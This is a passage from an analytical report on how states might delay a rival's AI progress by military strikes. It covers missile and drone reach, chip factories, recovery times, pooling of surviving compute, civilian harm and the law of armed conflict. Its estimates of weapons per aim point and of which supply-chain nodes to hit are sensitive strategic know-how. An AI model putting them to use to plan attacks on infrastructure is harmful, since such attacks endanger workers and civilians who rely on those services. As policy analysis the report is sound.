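The intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles are mostly nuclear. DIA wrote that China was only beginning to field cruise missiles that could threaten Alaska, Hawaii and the West Coast, and ships, submarines or aircraft would have to carry them most of the way. To strike the interior, those ships, submarines or aircraft would have to come close to the American coast. A few submarines might get that close, but they could not carry 900 missiles.

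China also has other uses for its missiles. In 2024 it practiced striking American forces in the Pacific as part of exercises to test its options for invading Taiwan, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025).

The United States has most of the world's large AI sites and most of the conventional weapons that could reach a rival's sites, so China would have to disable more sites with far fewer suitable weapons. That could change by 2035, when DIA expects China to have 5,000 cruise missiles and 4,000 hypersonic weapons in these categories. For now, a Chinese government that wanted to destroy American frontier compute by force would have to look for ways to attack from close by, or consider using missiles that normally carry nuclear warheads.

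### Cheap drones launched from nearby

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones launched from inside Russia. One base was more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine, far beyond the drones' range. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, including strategic bombers. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed 10. The attack therefore took about three drones per aircraft hit by Ukraine's count, or about six by the American estimate, close to the three to seven weapons per aim point in the worked example.

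Even at $5,000 each, all 117 drones together would have cost less than $600,000, under a quarter of the price of one JASSM missile. The drones' range did not limit the attack either, so an attack of this kind would remove much of the American advantage in reach. Adams told Congress that the drone threat to the US homeland, including its critical infrastructure, would probably grow, partly because it can be hard to tell who is behind an attack and what they intend.

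The evidence carries over to data centers only in part. Parked bombers are fragile, full of fuel and out in the open, while the computers at a data center are inside a building. Small drones carry little explosive, so a large campus might need many more of them per aim point. The drones that disabled Amazon's data centers in the Gulf were larger, and so is the American military's LUCAS drone, which costs $35,000 and has a range of roughly 500 miles. But LUCAS carries a 40-pound warhead, one twenty-fifth of a JASSM's payload. Per pound, it costs about a third as much as the missile:

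$35,000 ÷ 40 pounds = $875 per pound

$2.6 million ÷ 1,000 pounds = $2,600 per pound

Governments are also buying cheaper missiles with longer ranges. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to acquire 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles, according to Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026). If the Pentagon gets them, missile stocks will limit an American strike much less than they do now.

Cheap weapons don't reduce the number of sites, however. An attacker using short-range drones has to prepare separately near each one, and every preparation is a chance for the police or an intelligence service to discover the plan. Suppose the chance of discovery is 5 percent at each site. With five sites, the whole plan stays secret 77 percent of the time:

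0.95^5 ≈ 77%

With 30 sites it stays secret only 21 percent of the time:

0.95^30 ≈ 21%

Dispersal is therefore a better defense against this kind of attack than against missiles, because each extra site makes the attack easier to discover in a way that it doesn't for a missile strike.

An attacker's target list could also go out of date during preparation. Ukraine said its attack took more than 18 months to prepare. American sites are opening so fast that an attacker that chose its targets in September 2025 would have missed more than half of the sites operating a year later.

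A surprise drone attack is also hard to repeat. After the first one, a government could guard the surviving data centers, search for other drones and put up nets or jamming equipment, all of which cost little compared with a data center campus. Cheap drones might therefore be enough for a single attack on a few sites, but keeping dozens of sites closed for a year would probably still require missiles or aircraft.

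## Destroying chip factories or installed compute, and the delay each buys

An attack on data centers destroys chips that a country already has, while an attack on chip factories leaves those chips running but cuts off new ones. Monthly chip deliveries are now growing so fast that a country could replace even a huge loss of installed compute within a year, as long as its suppliers and builders kept to their plans.

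### How soon new chips replace lost ones

Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Total compute capacity seems to be growing at nearly the same rate, since Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that it grew 2.6-fold in a year.

Suppose a country's compute doubles every *T* months and an attack destroys a fraction *f* of it. If new chips keep arriving on schedule, then after *t* months the country has 2^(*t*/*T*) − *f* times its original compute, because it lacks only what the attack destroyed. It is back at its original level when that expression equals 1, which happens after:

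t = T × log2(1 + f)

With a doubling time of nine months, a country that lost 90 percent of its compute would recover in about eight months:

9 × log2(1.9) ≈ 8.3 months

| Share of compute lost | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 months | 5 months | 11 months |
| 90% | 6 months | 8 months | 17 months |
| 100% | 7 months | 9 months | 18 months |

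Even a country that lost every chip would recover in one doubling period, because the chips due in that period equal everything it had before. The seven-month column fits an older Epoch AI estimate that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The 18-month column shows what would happen if growth slowed a lot. Epoch AI sees some signs of slower growth since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

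Chip shipments are already large compared with the sites an attacker would try to destroy. According to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. At that rate, Broadcom alone ships as much compute every ten weeks as Colossus 2 contains. Its shipments for the quarter exceeded ChinaTalk's estimate of all the AI compute inside mainland China.

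Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so an owner that lost its chips would have to outbid other customers for replacements or wait. The formula describes a whole country whose planned deliveries continue, but one company within it could recover much more slowly.

### Why a halt in production works differently

Regaining the old level of compute is only part of the question, because an AI project may need more than the country had before the attack. If it needs *L* times as much, the delay from destroying installed chips is:

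delay = T × log2(1 + f ÷ L)

The delay shrinks as *L* grows, because the lost chips become a smaller part of what the project needs. A halt in production, by contrast, does not delay a project that already has enough chips, but it delays reaching any higher level of compute by the full length of the halt. The next table uses a nine-month doubling time and assumes that production resumes after 24 months at the rate it had reached when it stopped.

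| Compute the project needs, compared with the country's total before the attack | Loss of 90% of installed chips | 24-month halt in production | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount | 8 months | No delay | 32 months |
| Twice as much | 5 months | 24 months | 29 months |
| Ten times as much | 1 month | 24 months | 25 months |

In the first row, the two attacks together cause four times the delay of the attack on chips alone. A country with 10 percent of its compute left and no new deliveries can't begin to recover until the factories reopen.

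Operating compute would keep growing for a while after chip production stopped, because chips take time to ship and install. Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 but that only 12 to 16 million were running. Installing the rest would have raised the world's operating compute by a quarter to two-thirds. The gap may have narrowed since, as CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks during 2025.

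The value of attacking factories also depends on timing. If a country's compute doubles every nine months, it has only 6 percent of the compute it will have in three years, so halting production now would prevent nearly all the rest. But it already has 40 percent of what it will have in one year, and 79 percent of what it will have in three months. If an attacker waits for clear evidence that a project is close to success, most of the chips the project needs will already have left the factory.

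### The plants that make AI chips

An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips placed next to the processor. Chip fabs make the processors and the memory, and advanced packaging plants join them into one unit. Few companies can do any of these steps for the most advanced chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the processors and does much of the packaging.

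| Stage | Where most of the capacity is | Also in |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors | Taiwan | United States, South Korea |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Taiwan, Japan |
| Advanced packaging | Taiwan | South Korea, United States |
| The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | Netherlands | – |

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that moving this supply chain to the United States will take years. A TSMC plant in Arizona began making processors for Nvidia in 2025, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

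Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the output of AI chips in 2025, while the supply of processors did not. Losing packaging capacity would therefore have reduced output right away, whereas the industry could have absorbed some loss of processor production. Packaging plants are also more specialized than fabs, so destroying them would hurt AI more and ordinary electronics less, though their owners could probably rebuild them faster.

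Dust, vibration or a brief power failure can ruin the wafers in production at a chip fab, and the machines take a long time to install and adjust. But fabs have recovered quickly from moderate damage. In March 2021 a fire burned part of a Renesas plant in Japan that made chips for cars. The company restarted production in about a month and reached full capacity in about three, with help from customers and equipment makers. After a strong earthquake in Taiwan in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70 percent of its machines working again within ten hours.

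Destroying a plant would cause a much longer delay. TSMC began building its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024, about three and a half years later. A less advanced fab in Japan took a little over two and a half years. Both were built while the industry's suppliers were all operating. After an attack on several plants at once, their owners would be competing for the same machines and engineers, so rebuilding could take longer. But governments might shorten the delay by skipping permits or converting fabs that make other chips.

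A war could also close the plants without anyone bombing them. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) quotes Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, saying that an invasion would make its factories inoperable. A fab depends on foreign chemicals, spare parts, software and technical help, so an invader that captured the building intact might still be unable to use it. According to the same paper, specialists at single locations supply some of the machines and optical parts, and a war could destroy those sites too.

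For China, attacking the factories behind American AI would mean attacking third countries. Hitting the plants in Taiwan could bring the United States into the war even if no American data center had been attacked. South Korea and Japan have mutual defense treaties with the United States, and the Netherlands belongs to NATO. All of these countries would suffer from an attack on Taiwan alone, because fabs there also make processors for phones, computers and many other products. During the 2021 chip shortage, carmakers built millions fewer vehicles than planned, even though the shortage came mostly from a mismatch between orders and supply.

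The United States has little reason to destroy chip factories in Taiwan, because nearly all of its AI chips come from there. To cut off China's supply of foreign chips, it could instead tighten export rules and pursue smugglers. The factories it might attack are therefore the ones in China.

### China's own chip production

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes most of the processors for Huawei's AI chips. By ChinaTalk's estimate, Chinese-made chips account for about half of the AI compute inside the country:

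904,000 ÷ (904,000 + 460,000 + 452,000) ≈ 50 percent

The rest came from abroad, so a strike on Chinese fabs would have stopped only about half of the past supply. Stopping the other half would also have required blocking imports, including smuggled chips.

Once the import routes were closed, losing its own fabs might hurt China for longer than losing TSMC would hurt the United States. Export controls already keep China from buying the most advanced lithography machines and restrict some older ones. SMIC would have to replace lost foreign machines with Chinese ones or obtain foreign replacements secretly, though China has been investing heavily in its own toolmakers for this reason.

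China's planned growth is also slower than the world's recent growth. Its official total nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, which corresponds to doubling every eight months. But reaching the government's target for the end of 2030 would take only about one doubling every 25 months. At that rate, the country would need nearly two years to recover from the loss of 90 percent of its compute:

25 × log2(1.9) ≈ 23 months

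China may well exceed the target, especially if it can import more chips. Still, the same percentage loss could delay China much longer than the United States, where planned deliveries are larger relative to installed compute. The two countries also differ greatly in scale, with 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 going to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

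### A published model of both kinds of attack

A quantitative model published in 2026 compares these attacks in more detail. It measures progress by effective compute, which combines the number and speed of chips with the efficiency of the software. If a better method needs half as many operations for the same result, effective compute doubles on the same chips.

The model works in four steps:

1. It sets the effective compute needed for a given level of AI, such as a superhuman AI researcher or superintelligence. The levels come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress.
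2. It projects each country's compute from a forecast of global growth and Epoch AI's data on clusters and data centers. China starts with about 14 percent of the world total and falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack, on the assumption that the United States partly closes off imports, smuggling and remote access.
3. It estimates software progress with another AI Futures Project model, in which AI systems do a growing part of the research.
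4. It removes compute to represent an attack, recalculates the timeline, and compares the date of each AI level with the date in the original forecast.

The scenarios differ in what the attacker hits and whether it keeps hitting:

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect on progress |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centers only | The largest sites, with 50–90% of national compute | Very little delay |
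| Minimal, factories only | Frontier chip fabs and advanced packaging plants | A peak delay nearly ten times longer, but little if the attack comes late |
| Medium | Data centers and factories together | A similar peak, with less loss of effect in later attacks |
| Maximal | The same, followed by 90% of new compute each month | Much longer delay |

Destroying data centers alone achieves little because, as the stock-and-flow formula suggests, each year brings more compute than the last. The factory scenario assumes that ten or fewer plants do nearly all the frontier chipmaking and packaging, and that losing them would remove more than 90 percent of future compute for years. Striking only TSMC and SMIC would stall production even if the memory makers and toolmakers survived. China would lose SMIC's output and would also have fewer Nvidia chips to smuggle in.

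Attacking data centers as well as factories helps the attacker most when the attack comes late. By then, the defender would have little need for the surviving factories' output unless it had lost most of its installed chips. This agrees with the first row of the earlier table, where halting production had no effect on its own but added two years when the attacker also destroyed the chips.

The maximal scenario differs because the attacker also hits new data centers as they open. Some simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. If an attacker destroys 90 percent of the existing compute and 90 percent of everything added later, the country always has a tenth of what it would otherwise have had. With a nine-month doubling time, it reaches every level of compute 30 months late:

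9 × log2(10) ≈ 30 months

The delay from sustained bombing, unlike the delay from a single attack, doesn't shrink as the project's needs grow. But the attacker has to keep bombing for as long as it wants the delay to last. If new sites were added at the recent American pace, it would have to find and destroy almost three a month. If it also destroyed the chip factories, there would be fewer new chips to find.

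In the model's scenarios, attacks in the last year before superintelligence caused at most three years of delay. The model's author roughly estimates one to five years for such attacks in general. Early attacks can cause the longer delays because most of the necessary chips don't exist yet, but governments would have less evidence at that stage that the project was dangerous enough to justify war.

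An attacker would have to hit several dozen targets, counting both mainland data centers and the supply chain, to cause even a delay of several years. That fits the American site counts, since 42 sites held 90 percent of tracked capacity in September 2026 and the factories would add perhaps ten more. Each target could have several aim points, and destroying small sites as well would add more targets.

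The modeler considers a Chinese first strike on American AI almost infeasible, partly because there are many targets and China has a shorter reach. China also relies so heavily on imported Nvidia chips that attacking the American supply chain would damage its own AI industry. If the United States then retaliated in proportion, China would end up further behind than it started.

A rule of thumb from Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives similar delays. Under that rule, a tenfold advantage in compute is worth one to two years, and a country that lost 90 percent of its compute and couldn't replace it would have a tenfold disadvantage. This is only a rough check, because the rule compares two countries in peacetime, when the one behind can learn from the other's models and published research.

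### Pooling the surviving chips

After an attack, a government could take over its country's remaining compute and give most of it to one project. In the model, the leading developer receives 90 percent of the surviving compute and of all later additions, and uses it all for AI research and development. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium strike. After a strike on factories alone, the leading developer can end up ahead of the original schedule.

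That is possible because no developer uses most of a country's compute. OpenAI had about 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the United States has 72 percent of the world's compute, OpenAI's share of American compute was between 14 and 21 percent. Much of that served customers, and the published model assumes that customers initially use 37 percent of the leading developer's compute.

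Suppose the leading developer has 20 percent of the country's compute and uses 63 percent of that compute for research and development. The project then has 12.6 percent of the national total before the attack. The next table shows how much it would have immediately afterward if the attack destroyed the same share of everyone's chips.

| National compute destroyed | Project's compute without pooling, compared with before | Project's compute with pooling, compared with before |
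|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 357% |
| 75% | 25% | 179% |
| 90% | 10% | 71% |
| 99% | 1% | 7% |

The attacker would have to destroy 86 percent of the country's compute just to leave the project with less than it had before. Concentrating the attack on the leading developer's sites wouldn't change the last column, because the compute the project gets depends on how many chips survive nationwide.

Pooled chips would be less useful than these percentages suggest, because they would be of different types and spread across many sites, some with slow connections. If low-communication training raised the compute needed by half, as Epoch AI's estimate for eight sites implies, destroying 79 percent would be enough to leave the project with less usable compute than it started with. The government would also have to stop the chips' existing work, including profitable services that help pay for new data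 centers.

Concentrated ownership would make pooling easier in the United States. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Washington could get control of most American compute by dealing with these five companies. The companies might resist, but probably less after an attack on the country.

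Pooling compute after an attack will become less valuable if frontier developers' share of all compute grows as Epoch AI expects. If the leading developer already had half of the national total and still used 63 percent of its share for research and development, destroying 65 percent of the country's compute would set the project back. Government policy might bring about this level of concentration in China. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that Beijing will centralize its compute in clusters of 100,000 or more chips so that at least one Chinese developer can come close to matching the American ones. Pooling compute before an attack would also make a country's largest clusters more attractive targets.

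### If building slows or investors leave

The published model assumes that companies keep building data centers on their original schedule, with the government paying if necessary. This may be its most doubtful assumption, because the attack would give investors and insurers a reason to withdraw.

The recovery time is sensitive to what happens to the flow of new chips. After a 90 percent loss with a nine-month doubling time, the country would regain its old level as follows:

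| New chips after the attack | Time to regain the old level |
|---|---|
| Growing as planned | 8 months |
| Steady at the rate when the attack happened | 12 months |
| Steady at half that rate | 23 months |
| Steady at a tenth of that rate | About 10 years |

The first two rows are close, but they diverge later. If the project needs ten times the country's pre-attack compute, reaching that amount would take about 2.5 years on the original schedule. It would take almost 11 years if 90 percent of the chips were destroyed and deliveries never grew again, and almost 10 years if deliveries stopped growing but no chips were lost. Most of this delay comes from the loss of growth, so an attack could cause far more delay by frightening investors than by destroying chips.

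Deliveries would probably still grow somewhat if investors held spending steady, because AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. That growth would shorten the 12 months in the second row to about 10.

In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by five large technology companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Once that happens, a company has to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at the same pace. After an attack, lenders would want a higher return, and some would refuse to finance a site that a foreign power had threatened to bomb.

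Delays would also make the sites less profitable. Carnegie Endowment (2026) used a financial model to compare data center investments across countries and found that how soon a site can start operating matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. An attack could slow new projects by making transformers scarce, safety reviews longer and extra protection necessary. If the finding holds in wartime, a government trying to keep private investors would do better to speed up power connections than to offer tax breaks.

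The US government itself could pay for the construction. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which equals about 3 percent of American economic output. The United States spends roughly that much on its military, so it could afford the construction in a national emergency. But Congress would have to approve most of the money, and several months of debate would add that much to the delay.

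Whether investors pull out may depend on how the attack ends. If they expect the two countries to reach an agreement, they might resume building within weeks. The prospect of repeated attacks would discourage them more, as it seems to have discouraged Amazon from restoring its Gulf regions. The model's three-year limit could be too low if private money disappears and the government doesn't replace it. It would be about right, or too high, if the attack persuaded the government to spend more on AI than companies had planned.

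### If AI speeds up its own research

In the published model, AI systems take over more and more of AI research, so software improves faster as they become more capable. This feedback is the main reason late attacks cause fairly short delays. Bombing a data center can't undo discoveries researchers have already made, and each software improvement lets them do more with the chips they have left.

Suppose an attack destroys 90 percent of a country's chips and no new ones arrive. Software then has to become ten times as efficient to restore the country's effective compute. At a threefold improvement per year, that takes a little over two years:

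log(10) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.1 years

A tenfold gain in efficiency would take 3.3 years if efficiency doubled each year, and one year if it rose tenfold each year. Weak feedback would therefore make attacks more effective than the model suggests. It would also delay superintelligence, and the project would then need many chips that have not yet been made. Attacks on factories would therefore remain useful for longer, and the three-year limit would probably be too low.

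Very strong feedback could instead shorten the delay to superintelligence to months, because the surviving chips might be enough for automated researchers to find the remaining improvements. However, these researchers also run on chips, so an attack that destroyed 90 percent of the chips would remove much of the research workforce and most of the capacity to run experiments. If that cut the yearly improvement from threefold to about 1.7-fold, the two-year recovery in the example would take more than four years.

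An attack that destroyed most of a country's AI chips would slow its software research a lot if progress comes mainly from testing ideas on hundreds of thousands of chips. If AI systems can find improvements mostly by reasoning and running small tests, a single surviving campus might keep much of the research going. The country under attack would know better than the attacker how much its research depends on large experiments, because it could see which experiments its researchers were running.

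## Civilian services in the same buildings and the harm of losing them

If an attack destroyed 90 percent of a country's compute, and the government pooled the surviving chips and gave 90 percent of that capacity to one project, all other users would share 1 percent of the original amount. Many targeted buildings would also contain ordinary computers that run payments, email and hospital records.

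### What shares a building with AI chips

A payment system or a patient database runs mostly on ordinary processors, which cloud companies rent out. The AI chips may be in the next hall, in another building on the same campus, or at a site that shares only a power line and network cables. The more infrastructure the two kinds of computer share, the harder it is to disable the AI chips without also disabling the civilian services.

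It is hard to tell from outside what a building holds. Cloud customers typically choose a region rather than a building, according to The Intercept (2026). The Yandex sites that Ukraine hit in October 2026 contained three AI supercomputers and were also part of a cloud that hosts more than 50,000 businesses, according to Digital Economic Security Lab's *Data centre warfare* (2026), by researchers at Aalto University in Finland.

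The largest new American campuses, by contrast, hold mostly AI chips and serve one or a few developers, so destroying one probably wouldn't erase a bank's accounts.

Destroying a training campus would affect the public, because the chips that train models also run them. A campus can switch to answering users' requests as soon as a training run ends. More than a billion people use AI. Companies rely on it for programming and customer service, and doctors use it to draft notes and help read scans. These services are easier to restore than a lost database, since a copy of the model can run wherever suitable chips survive. But after a large attack there would be too few chips for everyone, and a government might reserve those that remained for its own project.

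### What people lost in 2026

The Yandex strikes stopped payments, online orders and taxi rides. Associated Press' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) also reports that arbitration courts had to cancel or postpone hearings. Some people couldn't reach the money in their Yandex Pay accounts. Meduza (2026) quotes one user's complaint: "All my money's on Yandex, so I have no money for food." Yandex said the funds were safe but couldn't say when everything would work again. The outages also affected services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar.

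The disruption extended to Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, where people couldn't order taxis or food. About 11 percent of public-sector internet domains in Tajikistan appear to use Yandex for email, according to the Digital Economic Security Lab. The Russian state was less exposed. About 5 percent of its domains in the researchers' sample depend directly on the company, though others may depend on it through intermediaries.

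Most services came back, but Yandex cannot restore 2.84 percent of the customer data in its cloud. Based on the cloud's size in 2025, the loss could be about 100,000 terabytes, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026).

The March attacks on Amazon data centers in the Gulf interrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software (Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Some customers lost their data permanently. Amazon said the damage had spread across several availability zones and exceeded what even its multi-zone services could withstand (Tangermann 2026, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*).

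Much of the world depends on Amazon's cloud region in Northern Virginia, more heavily than the Gulf or Russia depends on any single region. On October 20, 2025, a software fault there kept programs from finding one of Amazon's main databases. Snapchat, the payment app Venmo and Lloyds Bank in Britain all had problems. Downdetector, a website that collects outage complaints, received more than 17 million reports worldwide. The fault destroyed no machines, and Amazon fixed it in about 15 hours. An attack that wrecked the buildings could cause similar disruption for months, except for customers who managed to move elsewhere.

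### Deaths, fires and pollution

The attacks on data centers seem to have killed few people, if any. The fire at Sasovo injured no one, according to Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*, and the main news accounts of the other Yandex and Amazon strikes mention no deaths. This is weak evidence about how many people a larger attack would kill. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) conservatively estimates 27 attacks on data centers by October 17, and many of those involved small drones rather than missiles with 1,000-pound warheads.

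A finished data center needs few staff, but building one can take thousands of workers. When Meta announced its Louisiana campus in 2024, it expected up to 5,000 construction workers at the peak and about 500 permanent jobs. Owners often open one building while they construct the next, so an attack on a working data center could also hit a crowded construction site.

Suppose an attacker strikes 30 sites, each with 100 people on shift. Ten of the sites are still expanding and have 2,000 construction workers each during the day:

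| Time of attack | Staff at the sites | Construction workers | Total in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| At night, with no construction | 3,000 | None | 3,000 |
| During working hours | 3,000 | 20,000 | 23,000 |

A strike would not kill everyone at a site, and a warning could let most people leave. But a warning would also give the defender time to prepare its air defenses or shut the machines down safely.

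Weapons that don't reach their target endanger people elsewhere. In the 900-weapon example, 20 percent don't arrive, so 180 crash or get shot down somewhere else. With better air defenses, the attacker launches 2,100 weapons and 1,260 fail to arrive. Stronger defenses could therefore protect a campus while increasing the danger to towns under the flight path.

Fires could spread pollution beyond the site. The World Economic Forum says in a 2026 report on data center resilience that most data centers aim for at least 12 hours of backup power. The hypothetical campus with 500 megawatts of IT power draws about 650 megawatts in all. If it met this goal with diesel generators, it would need about 2.1 million liters of fuel:

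650,000 kilowatts × 12 hours × 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour ≈ 2.1 million liters

That much fuel would fill about 60 road tankers, though many AI campuses store less because they don't back up all their computers. A strike could set the fuel on fire or let it leak into the ground. Burning lithium-ion batteries give off toxic gases. Some cooling liquids contain PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *Report says data centres may add to PFAS pollution pressures*, but the liquid in most new AI servers is mainly water.

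CEOBS, a British charity that studies the environmental effects of war, says researchers understand these risks poorly and that news coverage has focused on lost services. Nobody has published a good estimate of how far pollution from a burning gigawatt campus would travel.

### When a data center is a lawful target

The law of armed conflict applies as soon as one state attacks another, whoever was right to use force. Its main rules for attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. China has joined it. The United States hasn't, but customary law, which binds every state, contains the same basic rules:

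- An attacker may target only military objectives. A data center is one if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage at the time.
- The expected harm to civilians and civilian objects must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. This is the rule of proportionality.
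- The attacker must take all feasible precautions to avoid or reduce that harm, for instance by checking the target, choosing the time and weapon carefully, and giving a warning when circumstances permit.

An object with both military and civilian uses can be a military objective. Kahn points out that American forces run some of their work on the same commercial clouds as banks and ride-hailing apps. News organizations reported that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to identify targets during the strikes on Iran.

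Lawyers disagree about how much military use is enough. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a cloud company's contract with the military isn't enough, because the particular data center must serve the military or be almost certain to do so. A data center that once trained a military model but has no further role doesn't qualify. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu of the US Military Academy, argues more broadly that such a contract can be enough to show an intended future use, and that very powerful computers may qualify before the military uses them. On this view, much of American frontier compute might meet the first half of the test, since its largest owners also work for the Pentagon.

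The second half, military advantage, is harder to meet when compute is dispersed. Alcala and Nasu write that even valuable computers may not be lawful targets if the enemy has several alternatives. Just Security considers the advantage still definite in that case, but too small to justify as much harm to civilians. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, however, says that attackers must assess the advantage without regard to backups. An attacker could answer the first two objections by hitting all the alternatives at once, but that would greatly increase the harm to civilians.

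The attacker's motive also matters. An attacker that expected the AI to control weapons or plan battles could describe the benefit of destroying the chips as a military advantage. A government worried that its rival would lose control of the AI would have more trouble making that argument. The proportionality rule weighs civilian harm against military advantage, and preventing an accident isn't obviously a military advantage, even if it might save many lives.

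Lawyers also disagree about the Amazon strikes. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call them likely war crimes and consider attacks on data centers generally unlawful, since a bomb can't hit only the military servers in a shared building. Just Security and ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) are more cautious because no public evidence shows whether any military was using the sites. Moffet and Travers' objection applies less to a campus that only one AI project occupies.

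### Whether knock-on harm counts

Even if a shared data center is a lawful target, the attacker has to judge whether the civilian harm would be excessive. The United States and Israel treat the whole of an indivisible building as a military objective and don't count damage to its civilian parts in that judgment, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does count it.

| Expected harm | American and Israeli view | ICRC view |
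|---|---|---|
| Deaths among staff and neighbors | Counts | Counts |
| Civilian servers destroyed in the target building | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Patients who die because a hospital loses its systems | Disputed | Counts |
| A service stops, with no physical harm | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Inconvenience, such as a canceled taxi | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

The third row is probably the most important for a large attack. According to Just Security, an attacker must consider foreseeable deaths and injuries from lost medical services under both views. Robert Kolb and Margaux Germanier of the University of Geneva read the first view differently in the Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace* (2025). As they describe it, a commander who bombs a power station doesn't have to consider harm to a hospital that loses its electricity, because that harm comes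 from ending the target's own civilian use. They reject this view and think such harm should count.

There is some evidence that people can die when hospitals lose computer services. In June 2024, a cyberattack disrupted blood services at London hospitals, and Kolb and Germanier attribute one death and 14 cases of moderate harm to it. An attack on dozens of data centers could affect many more hospitals, and for longer, but hospitals with paper procedures or their own servers would cope better.

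Financial harm is harder to classify. According to Just Security, losing access to a bank account counts only if it leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. The Yandex Pay user without money for food may have been close to that threshold, though a day without food is not severe hunger. The loss of 100,000 terabytes of data might count only if data is an "object" in the legal sense. States still disagree about that, according to UNIDIR (2026), and the ICRC has asked them to give more attention to protecting data.

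The law requires attackers to consider only harm they can foresee, and cloud companies rarely say which customers use which building. But after the Gulf and Yandex outages, no government could plausibly claim that it could not foresee that bombing a cloud provider's buildings would interrupt medical and financial services.

Thirty attacks might each look proportionate but together shut down a country's payments. *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* (Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, 2025) proposes legal reforms that cover this kind of cumulative harm, among other issues. If an attacker justifies each strike by its contribution to a larger plan to disable the country's AI, it seems inconsistent to judge the civilian harm one building at a time.

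### How harm grows with the number of sites

A service survives the loss of one data center if it has a working copy at another. Suppose a country has 30 equal cloud sites and a service keeps three copies at sites chosen at random. If an attacker destroys *m* sites, the chance that the service loses all three copies is:

[*m*(*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)] ÷ (30 × 29 × 28)

Many apps depend on several services. An online shop may need separate services for logins, payments, maps, messages and stock records. The last column of the next table shows the chance that such an app stops working if it needs all five and their copies are at independently chosen sites.

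| Sites destroyed | One service loses all its copies | An app that needs five services fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 3% | 14% |
| 15 | 11% | 45% |
| 20 | 28% | 81% |
| 27 | 72% | Nearly 100% |

Striking 10 sites instead of 3 roughly triples the size of the attack but makes the app more than a hundred times as likely to fail. After that, failures spread quickly through the economy. An attacker who stopped at three sites could therefore greatly underestimate how much a larger strike would affect civilians.

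Real backups would probably fail sooner than this. Customers often keep all their copies in one region, as many Amazon customers did in the Gulf. The surviving sites also need enough spare machines to take over the work. The Digital Economic Security Lab notes that Russia has 4.2 gigawatts of data center capacity, but that much of it is for mining cryptocurrency and can't run a bank's systems. Surviving AI halls might also be poor substitutes for ordinary cloud servers.

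The table also assumes that every target hosts ordinary cloud services. If 20 of the 30 sites hold only AI chips, destroying those 20 would not disrupt the payment system, though it might leave very little capacity for AI assistants.

Customers can also switch to a competitor, if the attacker hasn't hit it too. Yandex moved some of its work to other Russian clouds, including VK Cloud. On October 18, Ukraine struck a data center for the social network VKontakte, which belongs to the same company as VK Cloud. An attacker trying to disable a whole country's AI would probably hit several cloud companies at once, and all their customers would then be competing for spare machines.

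Some civilian services could move abroad. In 2022 Ukraine's government moved its most important systems to American cloud companies, which helped limit the damage from later Russian strikes. Russian law makes such moves harder by requiring companies to keep citizens' personal data in the country, and China also restricts data transfers. American companies would have more freedom to move, but few other countries have enough cloud capacity to take on their work, and foreign customers of American clouds would compete for the same machines.

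### Remote sites and separate campuses

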